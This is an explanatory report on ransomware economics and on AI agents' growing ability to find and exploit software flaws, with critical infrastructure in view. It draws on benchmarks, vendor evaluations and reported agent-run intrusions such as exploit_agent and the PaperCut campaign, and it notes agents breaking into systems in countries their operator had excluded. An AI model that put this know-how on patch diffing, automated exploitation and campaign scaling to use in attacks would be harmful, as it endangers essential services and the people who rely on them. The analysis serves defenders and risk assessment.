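# Autonomous AI ransomware and vulnerability exploitation as a threat to critical infrastructure

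## What is ransomware, and why are essential services exposed to it?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a computer's files, making them and the systems that rely on them unusable without the right key. The attackers offer to sell that key to the victim. In a ransomware campaign, criminals break into an organisation's systems, lock or steal its data, and demand payment. The attack can also disrupt services that depend on the data. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a May 2021 attack on Ireland's health service that cut staff off from appointment records, so that some surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations.

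So far, people have done most of the work in ransomware campaigns. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it finishes the task or fails. Almost every step of a ransomware campaign is done on a computer, so an agent could in principle carry it out. The effect on power, water or health care would depend on how ransomware makes money and why some victims cannot go without their systems while they recover.

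### How a campaign earns money

The ransomware business took its modern form in 2013 with CryptoLocker, a program from the criminal group behind GameOver Zeus. CryptoLocker combined strong public-key encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. Public-key encryption uses one key to lock data and a different key to unlock it. The criminals kept the second key to themselves, so victims could not recover it by analyzing the malware. Cryptocurrency let the criminals collect money quickly from anywhere and made it harder for police to identify the recipient.

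Until about 2017, ransomware mostly locked single devices. In 2018 the NCSC and Britain's National Crime Agency saw groups turn to the networks of large organisations, known as "big game hunting", because one such victim can pay far more than a household. Large organisations then prepared themselves better, and a company that can rebuild its files from a clean backup has little use for a decryption key. Criminals responded by copying the data before locking it. This enabled double extortion, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023) defines as demanding payment both to restore the encrypted data and to keep the stolen copy unpublished. TechTarget, in *Updated 'StopRansomware Guide' warns of shifting tactics*, dated the tactic's rise to 2019.

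Some groups have since stopped encrypting data and rely only on the threat to leak it. The NCSC found that criminals chose the method to suit the victim. They would encrypt the systems of a logistics company, which needs its data to function, but steal data from a health service, where patients' privacy is the greater concern. According to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of organised crime online, the threat to publish has become the main way to put pressure on victims, because many companies now cope better with losing data than with having it made public. This shift partly helps essential services, since theft without encryption leaves their machines running, but some attackers still do both.

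Most victims do not pay the ransom. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that 28% did in 2025, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*. A criminal therefore needs many victims, or a few very large ones, and has to consider what each attempt costs.

### Who does the work

A single gang rarely carries out every part of a ransomware attack. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group writes and maintains the malware and leases it to affiliates, who carry out the intrusions for a share of the proceeds. Initial access brokers break into networks or collect stolen passwords, then sell the access to others. *Organised Cybercrime*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes much of the business's efficiency to this specialisation. An affiliate can buy access from a broker, lease malware from a core group, and hire a money launderer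 to handle the proceeds.

The core group often supplies affiliates with much more than the ransomware itself. Public affiliate programmes, which Europol found open to almost anyone, may include tools for moving stolen data, a website for leaking it, and people to negotiate the ransom. In August 2025, the group DragonForce began selling analysis of a victim's stolen files, with draft letters and call scripts for pressuring the company. Joining can be cheap. The 2025 version of LockBit, a well-known ransomware brand, cost a little over €400. Other groups recruit affiliates selectively, and a few closed groups, such as Cl0p, write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. Europol counted more than 120 active brands in 2025, many of them short-lived, with the same people operating under several names.

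Qilin, the dominant ransomware brand of 2025, let the affiliates who carried out its intrusions keep 80–85% of each ransom. A share that large suggests that the skill to break in is probably scarcer than the malware. The figure is only a rough guide to what that skill is worth, because Qilin's offer was among the most generous on the market and affiliates have their own costs and risks.

The scarcity of skilled people matters because victims below some size are not worth their time. An affiliate's expected income from one intrusion is the chance that the victim pays, times the ransom, times the affiliate's share. With the 28% payment rate and Qilin's terms, a $1 million demand has an expected income of about $224,000 to $238,000, assuming that victims who pay do so in full. A $50,000 demand has an expected income of about $12,000, which must cover the price of access and every hour spent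 inside the network. Real payment rates surely differ between large and small victims, but some victims would still be too small to justify the work.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Some intruders log in with a stolen or guessed password. Others use a vulnerability, a flaw in the victim's software that lets an outsider do something the designers never meant to allow. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, a small update that fixes the flaw on every machine where someone installs the patch.

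A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that usually has a fix, but it can still be exploited wherever the fix has not been installed. Criminals have mostly used n-days. Zero-day exploits are expensive to develop, and the NCSC wrote in 2023, before AI models could do much of this work, that criminals did not need them because so many machines were unpatched. The notable exception was Cl0p, which exploited zero-days in several file-transfer products.

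A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the update to work out what the maker repaired. The patch window is the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that lack it. This window was already short. The NCSC found that in most cases a working exploit was widely available on criminal forums within a week. Defenders moved more slowly. The NCSC cited figures from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. About a tenth of the Microsoft Exchange email servers that the foundation tracked after a February 2023 patch, some 700 machines, were still vulnerable that June, and most of these were in businesses.

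Ransomware attacks don't require great skill. According to the NCSC, most incidents result from unpatched devices, poor passwords or the lack of multi-factor authentication, which requires an extra check, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. The agency avoided calling the victims careless. A large organisation that has absorbed several others may run thousands of systems and have no complete list of them.

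### Why essential services are exposed

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, health care, transport and finance. Many of these systems rely on two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, records and payroll. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment through controllers that open valves, start pumps and trip breakers. Ransomware crews usually understand IT well but know almost nothing about OT.

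The NCSC found that most break-ins are opportunistic: criminals scan the internet for a vulnerable product or buy access in bulk, and only afterwards sort through the victims to see who might pay. Essential services such as hospitals and water companies get caught in the first step like everyone else, but several of their features make them more likely to be picked out in the second.

Essential services are exposed to ransomware most obviously because people can't go long without them. A furniture maker that closes for a week loses a week's sales, but a hospital or fuel supplier has people depending on it within hours, which puts its managers under pressure to pay. Their equipment is also often old. Industrial controllers stay in service for decades, and installing a patch may mean stopping the process they control. *DarkSide Ransomware* (2021), an advisory from CISA and the FBI, told operators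 to patch IT promptly but to decide by risk which operational technology (OT) should be included in the patching programme at all. Some OT equipment therefore stays unpatched for a very long time.

A town's water utility or a rural clinic may also have nobody whose main job is security. Even a well-defended service can be disrupted by an attack on a supplier, and many essential services depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024, an attack on the payments processor Change Healthcare disrupted hospitals and pharmacies across the US. This dependence is one reason to put little faith in the "moral code" by which some gangs claim to spare hospitals and critical infrastructure. The NCSC pointed out that even a gang that meant it could not know which services depend on the company it is attacking.

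### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The ransomware group DarkSide had said publicly that it preferred to target rich companies rather than hospitals, schools and governments. In spring 2021 its ransomware infected computers at Colonial Pipeline. The company moved about 100 million gallons of fuel a day from the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor, roughly 45% of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast.

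Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reports that the attackers got in on April 29 through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that lets staff connect from outside. The account belonged to an old VPN profile that nobody was supposed to be using, and logging in required only a password. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the password was complicated and that the company's security tests had never found the profile. Yet Colonial had more than 100 people in IT and had spent over $200 million on IT in five years. According to the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, the attackers took nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before they locked anything.

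A Colonial Pipeline employee found the ransom note on an office system just before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7. A control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown, which staff began at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). Colonial had never before closed the whole line for more than a couple of hours.

Colonial shut down the pipeline itself because it did not know how far the malware had spread and wanted to keep it out of the OT network. CISA and the FBI saw no sign that the attackers had moved into that network, and a month later the investigators Colonial had hired had found none either. Blount defended the decision by saying that even a one percent chance that the malware had reached the OT network would have justified it. He had an interest in presenting the shutdown as a matter of safety, and Shier, in *What IT security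 teams can learn from the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack*, written for the security vendor Sophos, noted reports that money had mattered as much. With either motive, the loss of its office systems was enough to make the company shut down a pipeline whose pumps and valves still worked.

Restarting the pipeline also depended on the office systems. In *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the hearing record from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Blount said that staff ran small stretches by hand but judged that repairing the critical IT systems would be faster than running the whole line that way. Many of the people who knew how to run it by hand had retired. Service began to return on the evening of Wednesday, May 12, about five and a half days after the shutdown. By then drivers had been panic-buying, and by Senator Josh Hawley's count nearly 16,000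 filling stations had run out of fuel.

Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million, on May 8, the day after it found the ransom note. The decryption key worked, though Blount called it imperfect. The company also had good backups, but its experts needed days to work through them, and a month later it was still restoring finance systems. On June 7 the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoin, about 85% of the payment. It had traced the payment through the public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key. Bitcoin's price had fallen by then, so the seized coins were worth only $2.3 million.

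The ransom note came eight days after the break-in. The password opened only one account, so someone then had to find a way through the network, choose data worth stealing and install the ransomware. Criminals can buy software and access, but an experienced intruder can work on only a few victims at once. This has probably limited the number of serious attacks, and it has partly protected small utilities and clinics whose ransom would not justify the time. That protection could weaken if an AI model did the intruder's work.

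## What must a model do to run a ransomware campaign by itself?

To replace the human intruder, a model would have to do several different kinds of work in one operation. Breaking into a network is a technical problem, while judging what a company can afford and getting the money out safely are closer to business problems. *Cryptographic ransomware encryption detection* (2023), a survey of ways to detect ransomware while it is running, notes that earlier surveys differ on how many phases an attack has and how much each covers. It uses four because it focuses on encryption. The table below has eight because it includes choosing the victim and handling the money.

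The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It sorts these methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The table gives the matching tactics in brackets.

| Phase | What it takes | Why it is hard | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim (Reconnaissance) | A list of organisations within reach and an idea of what each could pay | Scans find machines, but a company's income and tolerance for downtime take research | A victim that is both vulnerable and able to pay |
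| First access (Initial Access, Execution) | A working exploit or a valid login, and code that runs on the victim's machine | Exploits often fail in practice, and security software may block the code | The intruder can run commands inside the network |
| Reconnaissance and credential theft (Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation) | A map of the network and an administrator's rights | Every network is different, and the first account usually has few rights | The intruder knows where the valuable data and backups are and has an account that can reach them |
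| Lateral movement (Lateral Movement) | Logins or flaws that work on other machines | Some machines sit on isolated networks, and spreading sets off alarms | Control of enough machines to hurt the victim |
| Data theft (Collection, Exfiltration) | A way to pick out damaging files and copy them out | Large transfers attract attention, and a thief can't read files that the victim had encrypted | Sensitive, readable data in the attacker's hands |
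| Encryption or disruption (Impact) | Encryption that the victim can't undo, and a key that the attacker keeps | Offline backups are out of reach, and security software may stop mass encryption | The victim can't work or recover quickly, but the attacker could still unlock the files |
| Extortion (partly Impact) | A believable threat and a way to negotiate | Most victims don't pay | The victim agrees to pay |
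| Collecting and laundering the money (no tactic) | A cryptocurrency address that the attacker controls and a route to spendable money | Police can trace payments on a public ledger, as they did with Colonial's | The attacker can spend the money |

Some tactics continue throughout the intrusion and have no row of their own. The attacker has to keep a channel open to the compromised machines (Command and Control) and hide from security software (Stealth) or disable it (Defense Impairment). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), hiding and disabling were a single tactic until April 2026, so older papers count 14 tactics, while the current list has 15. Real intruders also go back and forth between phases, for instance stealing more passwords each time they reach a new machine.

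The list is useful for checking claims that an AI system has run a whole attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York University prototype as enacting "the entire ransomware campaign with no human operator". The prototype surveyed a machine, picked out sensitive files, chose whether to encrypt, copy or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note. But the researchers assumed that the machine was already infected, and they left out gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines, negotiation and payment. The prototype therefore covered parts of several phases on one computer and skipped much of a human crew's work.

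### Which phases are critical?

A phase is critical if the campaign fails without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to an attack by a skilled crew of about ten people on a company of 75 to 250 employees, considering what would happen if the crew failed at each ATT&CK tactic.

The attack ends if the crew can't get in or can't run code once inside. If the crew loses contact with the compromised machines, it can't direct the attack. Without administrator rights, it is often stuck on the first machine. Other failures only weaken the attack. A crew that maps the network badly may still encrypt something, but it could miss the backups. Murray and colleagues treated Persistence, the tactic of keeping access after a restart or a password change, as optional because crews increasingly finish before they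 need it.

Data theft and encryption are partial substitutes, so a campaign needs only one of them, although double extortion needs both. The critical phases are therefore first access, enough control to reach something valuable, either theft or encryption, a demand the victim believes, and a way to receive the money. Lateral movement is also critical in most large organisations, but an attacker can skip it if the first machine already holds an important database.

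### What can a human supply cheaply?

An AI agent doesn't have to do every critical phase, since some take a human very little time or money. Core groups already run leak sites and payment portals for their affiliates, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), an analysis of the Conti ransomware group. One person can set up these sites, portals and rented servers once and use them for many victims. Murray and colleagues put a crew's spending on hardware and software at a few thousand dollars a month, and reported a fee of 1–3% for services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency. A human can also buy stolen credentials from an access broker, so the agent doesn't have to break in.

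Murray and colleagues counted sifting scan results for worthwhile companies and negotiating with victims among the crew's most time-consuming jobs. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware economy, found that victims who consider paying often hire a professional negotiator, so the attacker may have to bargain with an expert. A criminal could avoid both jobs by attacking whoever is vulnerable and setting a fixed price, but would probably collect less.

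Most of the labour in an attack takes place inside the network. Murray and colleagues estimated that a completed attack on a company of this size takes about ten person-days, though this is an informed guess because crews don't publish records of their hours. Spreading between machines, gaining higher privileges and finding the backups need a person at the keyboard, whereas ordinary scripts can already copy and encrypt the files. An agent that did only the keyboard work could save a crew much of its labour.

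### Four levels of autonomy

Calling an attack "autonomous" can mean very different things. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes a six-level scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, that runs from no tools to full autonomy. *CAI Fluency* (2025) describes a Level 3 system as one that can execute complete attack sequences in specific, well-defined scenarios. The scale covers technical tasks in attack and defence, such as scanning for, exploiting and repairing flaws. It doesn't cover who picks the victim or who receives the money, which matter a great deal in ransomware. The four levels below are this reference's own.

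| Level | The AI's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI advises | Answers questions and drafts text or code | Carries out every step |
| 2. AI performs tasks that a human sequences | Completes separate jobs, such as sorting stolen files | Checks the results and decides what comes next |
| 3. AI runs the intrusion after a human sets it up | Works through the network and steals or encrypts data without step-by-step direction | Chooses the victim, rents servers, may supply credentials, and handles payment |
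| 4. AI runs everything | Also chooses victims, obtains servers, negotiates and moves the money | Sets a general goal at most |

In JadePuffer, a 2026 attack, an agent encrypted a company's database. The attack belongs at Level 3 because a person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first credentials, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Other cases fall between levels. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack, investigated by the security vendor Bitdefender, in which a human operator did some parts and an agent did others.

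A criminal would probably gain the most by moving from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2, a person has to follow each intrusion, which limits how many can run at once. At Level 3, that person can prepare one campaign, leave it running and start on the next. Level 4 would mostly automate jobs that humans already do cheaply.

Level 4 would matter more to the police because an agent that found its own victims and paid for its own servers could, in principle, continue after they had arrested the person who started it. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who argued that people still direct agentic ransomware attacks and that the law can hold them accountable.

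### The arithmetic of a long chain

A Level 3 agent has to complete a long series of steps in one run. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing them all is *pⁿ*. The table uses 32 steps, the length of one simulated network attack that evaluators use to test models.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Chance with one retry at each step |
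|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

An agent that succeeds at 90% of its steps would finish only about one run in thirty. To finish half its runs, it would need to succeed at almost 98% of its steps.

If a model can retry each failed step once, its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. This assumes that each attempt has a 90% chance of success and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Both attempts then fail only one time in a hundred, so each step succeeds 99% of the time.

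Perfecting a single step helps much less. If the agent became perfect at one of the 32 steps and stayed at 90% on the others, its chance of finishing would rise from 3.4% to 3.8%. A model could therefore be very good at finding software flaws and still rarely complete a campaign. Improving one step matters much more when the agent almost always fails at it. If the agent had a 1% chance of getting into the network, a retry would raise that to only about 2%, and its chance of finishing would be no higher, however well it did the later steps. A human might solve this problem by buying access to the network.

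Human crews also have to succeed at every step. Murray and colleagues estimated success rates for each step of an attack by a ten-person crew without AI, ranging from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting data. Multiplying the rates for the nine uncertain steps gives a 6.4% chance of technical success, and only about 30% of victims pay after a technically successful attack. If running malicious code always worked, the chance of technical success would double to about 13%. One independent retry at every step would instead raise it from 6.4% to about 45%, although the real gain would be smaller because the estimates already allow for some second attempts. All of these estimates are shaky. The range for first access runs from 25% to 90%, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

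The agent must be able to recover from errors, which means detecting that a step failed, working out why, keeping track of what it has tried, and finding another way. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most of the 47 offensive research systems it reviewed were highly autonomous, but that their main failures were planning errors and losing track of earlier information. Either problem can make a retry fail. For example, an agent that has forgotten that an approach failed may try it again.

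An agent that can recover from a failed attempt may do so much faster than a person. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of the security firm Salt Security, told ITPro that a human attacker whose first attempt fails will wait, reassess and consult others, while an agent can correct itself and try again in under a minute.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The 72% figure assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which is often untrue. If the agent lacks necessary knowledge, or the target machine is on a separate network, trying again will fail for the same reason. If half of all failures are unrecoverable, the success rate per step is 94.5% instead of 99%, and the chance of finishing 32 steps falls to 16%.

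Some errors also stay hidden until they can't be fixed. An agent may encrypt a database but fail to store the key. Every later step can still appear to work, but the attacker has no key to sell and can't recover it by retrying.

Failed attempts can also alert the victim. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of the security vendor Sophos called attacks by an agent that fails and retries "noisy, but fast". Murray and colleagues cite data from the security vendor Barracuda showing that 44% of ransomware attacks in 2024 were exposed when lateral movement was detected. Once defenders know about an intruder, they can change passwords and disconnect machines, which lowers the chance of success at every remaining step. But if nobody watches the alerts at night, as at some small clinics, an agent may get as many retries as it needs.

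Dependence between steps can also help the attacker. Once an intruder has found a way to move between two machines, the same method often works on others. An administrator's password can make several later phases easier. If ten of the 32 steps repeated something that had already worked, and were almost certain to succeed, an agent with a 90% success rate on each of the rest would finish about 10% of its runs instead of 3%. Having alternative routes helps too. Murray and colleagues required their crew to both steal and encrypt data, but on their figures a crew that needed to do only one would succeed about 10% of the time instead of 6.4%.

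Differences between victims may matter most. If an agent succeeds at 98% of steps in poorly defended networks and 82% in well-defended ones, and attacks equal numbers of each, its average success rate per step is 90%. Over 32 steps, it would finish 52% of its attacks on the weak networks and almost none on the strong ones, or about 26% overall. That is roughly eight times the rate if every step had an independent 90% chance of success.

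Ransomware crews can tolerate a low success rate because they rarely need to break into one particular organisation. Murray and colleagues assumed that a human crew makes about 200 attempts a year. With a 6.4% success rate, it would complete about 13 attacks and collect roughly four ransoms, enough to keep ten people in business. An agent with an equally low success rate could still be profitable if each attempt cost little and the failures didn't lead the police to its operator.

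## How well can AI find and exploit software flaws?

If the operator of a ransomware agent hasn't bought access to a network, the agent has to break in by itself, for example through a software flaw. Breaking in through a flaw involves four separate tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

Finding a flaw means spotting a mistake in a program that an outsider could abuse. Reproducing it means building an input that reliably triggers it, often by crashing the program, which proves the flaw is real. Writing a working exploit means turning the flaw into a way to do what an intruder wants, such as run commands or read a database. The last task is using the exploit on a live target, whose owner may have configured the software unexpectedly or put it behind a firewall.

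An attacker using an n-day can skip the early tasks, because someone else has already found the flaw and often published a description of it. Many flaws turn out to be useless after an attacker has started working on them, since a bug that crashes a server may never give an intruder control of it. The number of flaws a model finds is therefore weak evidence of how many machines it could break into.

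### How a fix gives a flaw away

Comparing software before and after a patch, which the Hindustan Times likens to a game of spot the difference, makes a flaw easier to find. If a patch changes 40 lines of a million-line program, someone studying it knows that a flaw exists and can start with those 40 lines and the maker's notes on the change, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day has a million lines to consider and may be looking for a flaw that isn't there. The patched version also helps confirm the result, because an attack that works on the old version and fails on the new one has almost certainly hit the flaw that the maker repaired. This check is especially useful with language models, which can produce convincing accounts of flaws that don't exist.

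The comparison can still be difficult because an update may mix the security fix with hundreds of unrelated changes, and many companies ship compiled programs that people can't easily read. Even after finding the right line, an attacker has to work out how to reach it from outside. Mynavi News notes that this work used to take specialist knowledge and a lot of time, which is why attackers want to use a model for it.

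Attackers sometimes don't have to wait for the patch. A video of an attack on PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an early copy of the repaired code were public before the official fix came out on October 21, 2026.

### What the benchmarks measure

Early research found that AI was much better at exploiting known flaws than at finding them. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 publicly known flaws. When given the official description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two standard scanning tools exploited none. The sample was small and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a starting point.

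*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. It is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that numbers known flaws. The agent attacks a running copy of an application and must achieve one of eight results, such as reading the database, logging in as an administrator or taking the service offline. An automatic check confirms whether it succeeded. The agent receives a short description of the flaw in one version of the test and has to find the flaw itself in the other. The best agent in the original paper succeeded on 13% of the flaws. In early 2026, OpenAI reported a success rate of roughly 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in the company's own runs of the benchmark.

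*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the flawed program's source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. An input counts only if it triggers the flaw in the old version and not in the repaired one, the same before-and-after comparison that attackers use. The best agent in the paper's first version scored about 12%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported about 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview.

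Both benchmarks leave out parts of a real attack, so their scores don't measure the chance of breaking into a company. CyberGym stops once the agent has triggered the flaw, but an intruder would still have to use the flaw to gain control. CVE-Bench requires a working attack, but nobody is defending its applications. Its flaws are also public, so a recent model's training data may include descriptions of them. A CVE-Bench score of nine in ten also leaves little room to distinguish between strong models.

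### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic tested exploit writing more directly in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). It gave its models since-patched flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Both models were given the flaws, so the gap reflects their ability to write exploits rather than to find flaws. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so the exploits weren't complete attacks on a Firefox user.

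Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had reported. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an outsider crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in the file-sharing part of a related system called FreeBSD, was 17 years old. The model found it and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of the server, without human help after the initial request.

The model was better at finding flaws in Linux than at exploiting them. It found several that an attacker could trigger over the network, but the system's layered defences stopped it from using any of them to break in remotely. It did write exploits that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. These are still useful to a ransomware crew, which often starts with an account that has few rights.

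Anthropic was describing its own product, and outsiders could check only a small part of the claim at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and the company withheld the details. But Anthropic had professional reviewers examine 198 of the model's reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. A success rate would be more useful to defenders, because the classification doesn't show how often the model gets in or at what cost. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so an ordinary criminal can't get the full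 capability just by subscribing.

### A zero-day exploit that AI probably helped to build

The best public evidence on attackers' own use of AI comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers. In May 2026, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believed had been developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it for mass break-ins.

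The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, but brokers sell many stolen passwords, which makes that requirement easier to meet.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) was highly confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think Google's Gemini was involved. The script had teaching-style comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script.

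Language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. A developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the login check. Most automated tools look for crashes or unsafe handling of data, but this program neither crashed nor handled data unsafely. Finding the mistake required understanding what the login check was for. GTIG thinks current models are increasingly able to do this, although they still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies.

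GTIG alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered it. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can help write such an exploit than that criminals can use one successfully on live targets.

### exploit_agent

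As of September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). It had seen them use models for separate parts of an attack. For example, the North Korean group APT45 had sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

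GTIG's November report described a more automated system, called exploit_agent, which the team found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It was connected to several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and, without needing anyone's approval, ran it against sites that hadn't installed the update.

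Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker used models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. The models found the flaw by working out what a patch had repaired, which is much easier than discovering a zero-day.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and the records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so the operator was probably attacking real organisations. The stolen data may not have come from the AI's exploits, because the server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords. A Russian comment in a settings file called the project a "pilot", so it may have been at an early stage.

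On the four-level scale above, exploit_agent operated at Level 3 only in gaining initial access. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it, but a human may have run those.

### The PaperCut attacks

PaperCut makes software that schools, companies and public bodies use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, it warned customers that intruders were breaking into PaperCut servers, and it released emergency patches the next day. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) explains that the intruders combined two zero-days that together let someone run commands on the server without a password.

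Another campaign began on August 31, four days after the warning. By then patches existed for recent versions, so on those versions the flaws had become n-days. The security firm GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract attackers, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, ran hundreds of agents in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise's timeline puts almost all of the break-ins on September 1 and 2, though some news reports place the whole campaign in August.

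The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44, Greenwich time. The agents downloaded PaperCut's advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch, compared the copies, developed exploits, and tested them on patched and unpatched servers. They also built a small practice network and listed possible victims. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they ran commands on a real organisation's server in Australia. By 21:00 they had domain administrator rights there, which give control over nearly every account and computer on a typical office network.

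The mass campaign started the next morning. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised PaperCut systems, belonging to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.

| How far the attacker got | Victims | Share of all 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected passwords or similar credentials | 280 | 64% |
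| Took deeper secrets from the machine or network | 147 | 33% |
| Became domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

The attacker didn't follow up on every victim straight away, so some of the other networks might have been taken over too. The last row is therefore not a 3% success rate. Where the agents became administrators, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes. Unpatched older flaws or accounts with too many rights helped them in some networks. In at least one case, a web firewall kept them out completely.

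The attack came four days after the warning, but the attacker didn't start until the fourth day and then needed only an afternoon, so the gap is a poor measure of how fast AI can write an exploit. Security researchers had built working exploits within a day of disclosure, Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. The attacker's agents searched the internet for published exploits before building their own, so the model may have benefited from other people's work.

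Four days is not a clear break with the past either, since the NCSC had already found in 2023 that working exploits for most flaws were circulating within a week. The 26 seconds are also unremarkable, because an ordinary script can hit many servers that quickly once somebody has written it. AI probably made more difference to the amount of human work needed. The agents wrote the tools, found and fixed a bug in them during the campaign, and worked their way into very different networks. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second security firm's analysis based on files the attacker had left exposed, describes the same pattern of failures, code changes and waves of retries.

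A person was still involved. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the software once asked the attacker for permission to continue, and Blackpoint Cyber found records of the attacker interrupting the agents. The attacker's control was imperfect, however. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, but the agents broke into nine systems in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China.

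Almost half of the compromised systems (204) were in education, probably because many PaperCut customers are. Thirteen were in the category covering manufacturing, industry, energy and utilities, and eight were in health and social care. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access to another criminal.

Installing updates quickly would have helped many of these victims but not all PaperCut users. The security firm Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations it tracks ran versions that had no patch at the time. Their owners had to upgrade to a newer version or cut the server off from the internet.

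### What the counts can and cannot attribute to AI

PaperCut and exploit_agent are individual cases, so they can't show whether exploitation is rising overall. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), GTIG examined the totals and concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The evidence is stronger for discovery.

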